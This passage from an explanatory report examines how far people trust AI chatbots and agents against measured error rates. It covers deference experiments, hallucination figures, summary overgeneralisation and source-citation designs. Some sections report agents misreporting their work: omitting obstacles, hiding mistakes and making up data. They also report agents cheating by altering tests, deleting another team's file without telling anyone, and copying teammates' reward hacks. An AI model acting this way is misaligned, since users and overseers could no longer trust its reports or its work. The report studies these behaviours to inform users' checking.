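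The innocent explanation is quite convincing for code, because running a program is usually a better check than asking Claude why it wrote it that way. It is less convincing for documents, because a market report can't be run, and its charts and headings don't show whether its figures are right. The published comparison combines documents with code and apps, so it can't separate the two explanations. If polish stops people from asking questions, they should also ask fewer when Claude writes a report.

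The drops are also small, between three and five conversations in every hundred. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out anyone who took the first answer and left. The other chat logs don't show people being less careful with technical work either, since Biswas and Lin found the most scrutiny in conversations that began with a request for technical help.

### Following wrong answers

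Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers are stronger evidence that people fail to check its work. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about the result.

They tested this with seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a made-up puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $5.50 together, and the notebook costs $5 more than the pen. Many people answer that the pen costs 50 cents, but it costs 25. Anyone can check such an answer in a few seconds by adding up the prices, so people who follow the rules they describe should catch most mistakes.

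In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a short explanation, to about half.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
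| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

The figure of 79.8% exaggerates how often the chatbot misled people. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, many of them presumably by choosing the same tempting answer. Someone who already thought the pen cost 50 cents was not misled when the chatbot gave the same answer. If people would otherwise have done as well as those without a chatbot, wrong advice led them to miss a right answer on roughly 27% of the puzzles on which they consulted it, which is still a lot for puzzles that are so easy to check.

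Deference to the chatbot produced the 25-point gain when it was right, although a summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave work, concludes that "the danger wasn't AI. It was deference to AI." On these figures, access to the chatbot would raise people's average score if it was right more than about 36% of the time. A normal chatbot does much better than that on such puzzles, so the habit of following it would usually help people, but it does harm on the kinds of question where the chatbot is often wrong.

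People with the chatbot were also more confident (77.0% compared with 65.3%). Some of this increase was justified, because they were also more accurate (roughly 51% compared with 46%), but their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy.

Marcoccia and colleagues also counted how often people declined to answer the film questions that the AI almost always got wrong. In their first two experiments, people without AI declined 36% and 44% of these questions, while people who could consult AI declined 6% and 3%. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared unprompted, as summaries on search pages do, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. A rule like "don't ask a chatbot for facts" doesn't protect people in that situation, because they never get to decide whether to ask.

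Across the conditions with nothing at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the film questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

### Would people take more care if it mattered?

One reply is that participants in these experiments had little reason to care. They answered puzzles and film trivia for a small payment, and a mistake did them no harm. People say they don't bother checking when the stakes are low, so these participants may have been following their own rules.

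Shaw and Nave tested this in another experiment with 450 people. Some received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
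| Correct with the chatbot available but wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People got better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, rejecting twice as many wrong answers and following slightly more right ones. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw, and did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Because the researchers introduced the money and the feedback together, we can't tell which helped.

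People with AI declined to answer 2% of questions, and this rose to 8% when Marcoccia and colleagues reminded them before every question that ten cents was at stake. People without AI declined 41%, so small stakes closed only a little of the gap.

These results are hard to extend to decisions with serious consequences. A parent with a feverish child has far more reason to be careful than someone who might lose ten cents, and none of these experiments involves comparable stakes. In other ways, though, people may be more careful in the laboratory than they usually are. Participants know that researchers will look at their answers, they have nothing else to do, and they are reminded of the stakes, whereas Marta gets no reminder of what a late tax payment costs when she asks the chatbot a question.

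### What people learn from an AI's mistakes

People who use AI long enough to see it fail might start to follow their rules more closely. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly people learn from an adviser's record. Psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was in fact GPT-4.5 instructed to argue for a particular answer.

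In the first four discussions, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had answered. Students learned the correct answer after each discussion in one experiment but not in another. The table gives the share of students who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth discussion.

| Adviser's record in the first four discussions | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
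|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students didn't have the correct answers, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. But they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). This is some of the best evidence that a person can suspect an AI is unreliable and still act on its advice, although the students gave these ratings only after the last discussion.

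The fifth question was one the student had felt very unsure about, so they had little to lose by switching. In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. They also decided at random who would learn the correct answers. Among students who learned them, 67% gave in to an adviser with a perfect record and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Among the others, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

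Few real chatbots are wrong every time or instructed to win an argument by any means. Still, the experiments show that trust began high and students lost it only when they found out about mistakes. Anthis and colleagues also let people see each of an AI tool's failures, and people bid less to use it as the failures added up. Neither team tested whether trust recovers once an AI improves.

Outside the laboratory, how soon people discover a mistake depends on the task. A programmer can see within seconds that code doesn't run. Someone given the wrong tax date might learn of the mistake only when a penalty notice arrives, and someone reading a summary may never learn that it left something out. Experience should therefore teach people least about tasks where mistakes are hard to notice, which are the tasks where they most need a rule.

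### Experienced users

People who use AI a lot don't seem to judge its benefits much better. In the smaller of the two studies on time savings, frequent AI users expected about the same savings as other people. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which professional software developers worked 19% more slowly with AI, contrary to expectations, though coding tools have improved greatly since.

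Confidence may also grow with use. In surveys for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of people who believed all of an AI's results on simple problems were correct rose from 22% to 48% over three rounds. But the rounds had only 19, 32 and 23 respondents, and the AI tools may have improved between them.

Records from coding agents show what experienced people do when the outcome matters to them. Anthropic's engineers gave Claude Code more work over time, and the company later studied the tool's users in general. New users let the agent take every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. That share exceeds 40% among people who have used it for about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. But these experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

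One interpretation is that experienced users have found a better way to check. They let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, because people who must approve every small step soon click "yes" without checking. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* supports this, reporting that experienced users interrupt more during complex tasks and when something seems unusual.

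Part of the change has simpler causes. Anthropic points out in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) that Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Some people may therefore just have set it up the way they like. Experienced users also give it more ambitious tasks, which create more reasons to step in. And people who were unhappy with its work probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

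The rise in interruptions may not mean that people watch more closely, either. Someone who is asked to approve every action can refuse a bad one, but someone who has turned approvals off can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore become more common even if people caught the same number of mistakes as before, and the published figures don't include how many mistakes got through.

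## How often language models err on different tasks, set against where people trust them

The number of mistakes that get through depends partly on how many the models make. Each of the three views includes an assumption about that error rate, but the published figures are easy to misread. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report from August 2025, found errors in 4.5% of the claims GPT-5 Thinking made in answer to typical ChatGPT prompts. A later OpenAI test put GPT-5 Thinking's error rate at 1.1%. Both figures are for nominally the same model, so most of the drop probably comes from a change in the test.

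An error rate means little unless you know what the testers counted as an error and how they picked the questions. Some testers deliberately collect questions that models get wrong, which makes it easier to tell good models from better ones but overstates how often people meet errors in everyday use.

### Looking up facts

The later test used thousands of prompts that OpenAI designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Another AI model, with access to the web, looked for false claims in the answers. Aigazine gives the results:

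| | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The second column is higher because most answers contain several claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, and mistakes are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one mistake is

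1 − 0.992ⁿ

For seven claims this comes to 5.5%, close to the measured figure for GPT-5.2, and for 30 claims, 21%. A marathon plan is therefore much more likely to contain a mistake than a one-line reply, even if the model is equally reliable on each fact. The calculation is rough, because mistakes tend to cluster in subjects where the model is weak, and the grader may have missed some mistakes.

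The faster models, which answer without reasoning at length, did worse. CCStartup's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports that 9.6% of the standard GPT-5's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. These figures come from the August test, so the fair comparison is with GPT-5 Thinking's 4.5%.

In the August test, the models could search the web. Without search, GPT-5 Thinking answered 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, according to the same system card. But the gap between 40% and 4.5% doesn't measure how much search helps, because the questions were also different. SimpleQA was built from questions that earlier GPT models had gotten wrong. Marta's question about the tax date probably falls between the two sets, since it is an ordinary question, but the answer varies by country and can change from year to year.

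OpenAI also tests models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, as in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These are real conversations, but a sample of known failures can't show how common failures are, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in such conversations than the model it replaced, and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance.

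A user can't decide whether to check an answer from the relative reduction in errors alone. If the old model got 20% of high-stakes claims wrong, the new one gets 9.5% wrong, but if the old rate was 2%, the new rate is just under 1%. With the costs assumed earlier, Marta should look up her tax date if the error rate is above 5%, so she needs to know the new model's actual error rate.

### News and references

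Answers to news questions had far more problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judge about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The chatbots gave these answers in May and June 2025 to questions about events then in the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

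The 45% includes answers with sourcing problems, so not all of those answers were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers. An answer could fail because it gave no source or because the source didn't support what it said. About 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as outdated information. The 20% figure is the relevant one for someone who only wants to know who won an election, but both figures matter to someone who plans to quote the answer.

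Language models used to invent many of their references. Blake (2026), in *AI Misalignment Incidents OpenAI Disclosed Include*, describes a May 2024 study that asked chatbots for the papers behind medical reviews. GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its references and Google's Bard 91.4%. In the 2026 study of reference hallucinations mentioned earlier, models invented 3% to 13% of links. The improvement is surely large, but its exact rate can't be calculated from these studies because they counted different things.

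Even when a chatbot cites a real link, the page may not support the claim. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that a chatbot may also cite a page that only cites the original source.

### Medicine and law

For health questions, the model's error rate can be very different from the user's. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

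Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some people left out symptoms, and some received the right suggestion but didn't pick it. A parent who types "my son has a fever" may therefore get poor advice from a model that would do well in a medical exam. These models are now old, and newer ones might ask for the missing symptoms.

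Legal research tools can make many errors even when they have a database to search. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to commercial tools that look up cases before answering. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, for example by misstating the law or citing a real case for something it didn't decide. The researchers ran the tests in 2024 and deliberately included some questions with false premises, so the rates are too high for ordinary questions today. But the tools were made for lawyers, and a tenant using a general chatbot in 2024 would probably have got worse answers, since GPT-4 without such a database hallucinated on 43% of the questions.

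### Summaries

A summary can be wrong even if every fact in it comes from the original. Suppose a trial finds that a drug helped 60 adults with mild asthma. If a summary then says "the drug helps people with asthma", it turns a result about a small group into a general claim.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts to measure how often the models overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did worst, overgeneralising in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher for models than for human writers. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

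These rates apply to scientific papers, where a small change of wording matters a lot. A summary of a meeting may lose nothing important if "some customers" becomes "customers". A model also doesn't always need to keep every qualification, since a reader who asks for two sentences is asking for some details to be left out.

### Success in ordinary conversations

Most of these tests used questions chosen by researchers. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, instead studied a million of people's conversations with Claude from 13 to 20 November 2025. They had Claude read each conversation and judge whether it had completed the task successfully.

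| | Judged successful |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 67% |
| Developing and debugging software | 61% |
| Managing personal life and everyday tasks | 78% |

The remaining 33% is not the share of conversations in which Claude said something false. A conversation can fail without any false claim, for example because the user gave up or the code still had a bug. It can also look successful because neither Claude nor the user noticed a mistake. The researchers checked Claude's judgements against a person's on only a small set of conversations, and they describe the measure as "directionally accurate", which means it is better for comparing tasks than for estimating a precise rate.

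People also choose what to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rate overstates how Claude would do on a random selection of tasks. A high rate may then partly reflect users' good judgement, which would support the view that people divide tasks sensibly. The rate could also stay the same when a better model comes out, because people would start giving it harder work.

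Claude succeeded less often on longer tasks. On requests businesses sent through Anthropic's programming interface, its success rate fell from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more. In ordinary chats, the rate fell much more slowly with length. Appel and colleagues suggest that this is because chat users break a long job into steps and correct Claude along the way, whereas each business request in the data was a single exchange.

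The level of education needed to understand a request mattered less. Claude succeeded on 70% of tasks that needed less than a high-school education and on 66% of college-level ones. heise's *AI Use*, a news article about the report, adds that errors in complex work are often harder to detect. This could matter more than the four-point drop. As an invented example, if users noticed 90% of the failures on simple tasks and half of those on complex ones, failures would go unnoticed in 3% of simple tasks and 17% of complex ones.

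### Work that agents report as finished

When a chatbot writes a few lines of code, the user can run them to check them. An agent may work for hours and then summarise what it did, and the user often has little except that summary by which to judge the work. An agent's error rate should therefore include false and incomplete reports as well as faulty code.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests from November 2026 in which its newest models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. For example, an agent that can't find last year's sales figures might estimate them and deliver a forecast without saying so. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the new models "performed similarly to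 GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations".

Such omissions also happen outside planned tests. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. These cases don't show how often this happens, since nobody knows how many similar ones went unnoticed. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 also complained that it ended tasks too soon, despite excellent benchmark results. OpenAI thinks some testers used a version without the last improvements.

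Agents can also cheat, for instance by altering the test meant to check their work. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a file another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

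| | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates in everyday use will probably differ from these, because many everyday tasks offer no shortcut. The differences between models are more informative, since all of them faced the same scenarios.

Running tests is a popular way to check an agent's code, but it is less reliable when the agent cheats. Suppose an agent does 60 of 100 programming jobs properly, fails the tests on 32 and passes them by cheating on 8. A user who accepts only work that passes the tests avoids the 32 failures, but 8 of the 68 accepted jobs, or about 12%, are still bad.

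How often agents cheat also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped little, and most agents still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A user who has watched one agent work honestly alone therefore knows little about how it will behave in a team.

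### What brainstorming costs

Models are good at brainstorming, a task most people would say can't be done wrong. The consultants who used GPT-4 to develop a new product produced much better ideas and plans than those who didn't. Brainstorming with models also has drawbacks, but they are easy to overlook because they don't show up in a single list of ideas.

People who use the same model can end up with similar ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some had no help, some could get one idea from GPT-4 and some could get up to five. Readers who didn't know which writers had help rated the stories by those who could get up to five ideas as 8.1% more novel than those by writers without help. But stories by writers who could get one idea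 were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories by people who wrote alone.

Each writer gained from the model, but the collection as a whole became less varied. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and also found a loss of variety. Ideas from people with ChatGPT were less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons. Asked to invent a toy made from a brick and a fan, nine people working separately called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

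Whether it matters that a chatbot gives many people the same idea depends on what the idea is for. It rarely matters if thousands of families get the same suggestion for a rainy afternoon, but a shop name has to differ from its competitors' names. Suppose a chatbot suggests the same name to one shopkeeper in 20, and Marta uses it. If 30 others in her trade also use a name from the chatbot, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) that at least one of them has the same name as hers. Marta can't detect this risk by reading the name, even if she is a good judge of names.

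Ideas can also look better than they turn out to be. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had experts in language technology compare research proposals without knowing who wrote them. The reviewers rated proposals from an AI system as more novel than those from human experts (5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale), which seemed to show that the AI had better ideas.

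In a follow-up by the same researchers, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas, assigned at random, and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts reviewed the papers. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness, and the AI's earlier lead disappeared.

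The experiment covered one field and a fairly small number of projects, and the ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Newer models may well propose ideas that hold up better. Still, the experiment is a good argument against judging an idea only by how promising it sounds. How it sounds is almost all that matters for a shop name, but a business plan also has to work in practice, and a person who tries the first plausible plan may lose months.

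### Trust and error side by side

The table compares these results with people's trust. The first five trust scores are the Edinburgh students' averages, out of five. The percentages are the shares of UK adults who trusted chatbots at least somewhat on that subject.

| Task | Trust | What testers found | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | 26–73% of science summaries overgeneralised | Three worst of ten, published 2025 |
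| Coding | 3.01 | 39% of conversations not successful | Claude, November 2025 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 5.8% of answers with a major error | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| Generating ideas | 2.73 | Stories up to 10.7% more alike | GPT-4, published 2024 |
| Sourcing references | 2.19 | 3–13% of links invented | Commercial models, published 2026 |
| Legal questions | 69% | 17–33% of answers hallucinated | Specialist legal tools, 2024 |
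| Health questions | 67% | Users missed the relevant condition in over 65% of cases | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ |
| News | Not asked | 45% of answers with a significant problem | Four chatbots, mid-2025 |

Each row of the third column counts a different kind of problem, so the column doesn't give a reliable ranking of the tasks. An overgeneralised summary, for example, is a smaller failure than an invented court case. But some of the differences are large enough to be meaningful anyway.

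Students trusted ChatGPT least for references, and models did invent a large share of them. Students may now be more suspicious than they need to be, but a reference is quick to check, so the extra suspicion does little harm.

The clearest mismatch between trust and accuracy is in summarising. Students trusted ChatGPT most for this task, yet several models regularly overstated the findings of the texts they summarised. People also trust chatbots about as much on law as on public services, although even specialist legal tools made frequent mistakes.

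People trust models highly for coding even though models often fail at it, but that trust is probably reasonable as long as the user can run the code and the agent hasn't tampered with the tests. People may trust models too little for looking things up. Students gave this use a middling trust score, and many people prefer a search engine for facts, but the best models now make major errors in a fairly small share of everyday answers.

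These results fit the earlier suggestion that students' trust depends partly on which errors they notice. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the students rated ChatGPT in general and nobody measured the errors in the answers they received.

### When writing requests contain facts

The rule "check facts, not writing" works poorly when one answer contains both, as in the marathon plan. Marta might ask for a paragraph about the soap she sells, and the chatbot might add the medical claim that lavender oil relieves eczema. Because the paragraph reads well and she thinks of it as advertising, she might print it on the label without checking it.

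Suppose she makes 200 requests in a year, 100 of them factual questions and 100 writing tasks. The error rates are invented.

| | Requests | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about well-known facts | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Questions about obscure or local facts | 50 | 12% | 6 |
| Rewording of text she wrote herself | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| New text to which the model adds facts | 50 | 10% | 5 |

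The average error rate is 7% for factual questions and 6% for writing, so her rule separates two groups that hardly differ. If she checks only the factual questions, and every check works, her 100 checks catch 7 of the 13 errors. If she instead checks the obscure facts and the new text, 100 checks catch 11. She would do better to ask whether the answer contains a specific claim that she didn't supply and that few people would know.

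The example works because error rates differ more within each category than between the two. Real measurements suggest that this is common but don't prove it. On the same agent tasks, one model cheated in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%. In Vaid's networks, the rate depended on what an agent's neighbours did. However, Appel and colleagues found a 17-point gap between software and personal tasks, slightly more than the 15-point gap between the shortest and longest business requests. The type of task is therefore worth knowing, but averages over thousands of conversations hide most of the variation between the individual requests that a person has to decide whether to check.

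In Anthropic's (2026) data from February, experienced users of Claude were more likely to get a successful response. PPC Land puts the difference at about 10%. Experienced users may write better requests or have a better sense of what Claude can do. Either way, a colleague's advice about which tasks to trust a chatbot with may not work for someone who uses it differently.

### Rules go out of date

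Someone who learned in 2023 never to ask a chatbot for facts had good reasons, because many chatbots couldn't search the web and the references they gave were often invented. A person who still follows the rule in late 2026 is probably checking too much. For Marta, looking up a tax date takes ten minutes and saves 200 minutes if the chatbot was wrong. At an error rate of 12%, looking it up saved an average of 24 minutes, so it was clearly worthwhile. If the rate has fallen to 1%, it saves an average of two minutes, and she loses eight minutes on average each time she checks.

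Many people have evidently relaxed the rule. PPC Land reports that simple factual questions, such as those about sports results, the weather and products, became more common on Claude between early 2025 and February 2026. Part of the increase came from new users attracted by Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising, so it doesn't show that existing users changed their minds.

Other old rules have become too lenient. In 2023, a chatbot without search would often decline to discuss recent events because its training had ended before they happened, so a user could reasonably conclude that it had some basis for any answer it did give. Chatbots with search rarely decline. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims then circulating in the news. They declined to answer 31%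 of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, while the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard chose topics on which false stories were spreading, so chatbots would repeat false claims far less often on ordinary news questions. But the shift from declining to answering confidently affects any question about recent events.

"If it passes the tests, it's fine" was also a good rule for short pieces of code that a person pasted in and ran, but it is much riskier with an agent that can edit the tests. The user may not notice the difference, because the tests pass in both cases.

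A user's rule about when to trust a model can go out of date within weeks. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Someone who had learned that autumn that Astra usually mentioned a missing file would have found GPT-6.2 less likely to do so, even though it was better at many tasks. GPT-5.1 Thinking had likewise made more false claims than GPT-5 Thinking. A new version is usually at least as reliable as the last on average, but it is sometimes less reliable at the task a user cares about.

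## Interface designs that help people judge a single answer

Even with a good rule about which tasks to trust a chatbot with, Marta can't know whether one particular tax date is right. The answer itself might help her judge if it includes an explanation, a link to a source, a statement of uncertainty, or highlighting on the part most likely to be wrong.

To help people judge answers, a design has to widen the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Many designs aim to make people rely on AI less, which isn't always better. Suppose people accept 80% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a warning lowers these figures to 60% and 40%. The gap is still 20 points, so people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, then for every 100 answers they now accept 2 fewer wrong ones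 and 18 fewer right ones.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually add supporting details to an answer. In the experiment with 308 people mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues tested whether these details help. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a reply from an invented AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

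| | Theta right | Theta wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

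The design that best helps people avoid mistakes may not produce the most right answers. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong only 10% of the time, they would get about 74% of questions right with explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone and 69% with sources alone. Sources alone would do better than the combination only if the AI was wrong more than about 43% of the time.

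Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. On the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

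That seems worth trying, but the evidence comes from only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. None of the right answers came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how many right answers people would reject because of a small mistake in the explanation. Even when an explanation disproved its own answer, people still agreed with the answer more than two thirds of the time.

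### Opening the source

The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, but participants opened a source on only 26% of the questions that came with links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when they had none. When Theta was right, the difference associated with opening a source was smaller, at 81.7% compared with 74.8%. People chose whether to open a source, so some of the difference may come from who opened them and on which questions.

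A cited source helps a person catch a chatbot's mistake only if they open the source, it contradicts the answer, and they notice the contradiction. Suppose someone opens 40% of sources, 70% of those sources contradict the mistake, and the person notices 60% of the contradictions. They would then catch about 17% of mistakes (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6). If they opened every source, they would still catch only 42%.

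People opened sources more often in two experiments from 2026. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people judge an assistant's advice on everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. They opened sources for 46% of replies, or 37% when the assistant had first asked about their preferences, though this difference could be due to chance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked people medical questions. Those who saw ordinary AI answers clicked a link in about 56% of those answers.

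Both figures are probably higher than in everyday use, because the participants were in a study and had been asked to judge the answers. Being watched also seems to make people click on sources more. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud as they used ChatGPT, and the source-clicking rate was 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

The cited page also has to support the claim. In the European broadcasters' test from mid-2025, 31% of chatbots' news answers had significant sourcing problems. Readers may not notice when the page contradicts the answer. In a pilot for Zheng and colleagues' experiment, 21 people each reviewed a reply that contradicted its source, and only one identified the error.

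Other mistakes don't show up when people check the source. In the main experiment, a faulty reply might recommend a lock that would take two weeks to install, although the user needed it within one. The source also listed two weeks, so people could find the mistake only by comparing the reply with their own requirements.

Links can also reassure people who never open them. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants said that just seeing sources made an answer more credible. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though they agreed with Theta less often. Phrases like "research shows" may reassure people in a similar way, and chatbots in the logged conversations often used them without a link.

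### Doubt in words

A chatbot can also say that it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. One group had no AI, and the others saw AI answers that were wrong half the time. Half of the answers shown to one of these groups began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems", and half of those shown to another began with a phrase like "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

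People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no expression of doubt. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal expressions of doubt had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

The researchers added the phrases expressing doubt at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They may have helped by making people think harder or look the answer up. Phrases that appeared mostly on wrong answers should help more.

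Small changes in wording can make a large difference. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the share of people who relied on an answer introduced by each of a long list of phrases, including these:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
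| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean almost the same thing, yet their figures are 32 points apart. The figures are rough, however, because they all come in steps of four points, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase.

The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with 50 people playing a trivia game. Players saw a question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but never the answer. They could rely on the AI, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look up the answer later, which scored nothing.

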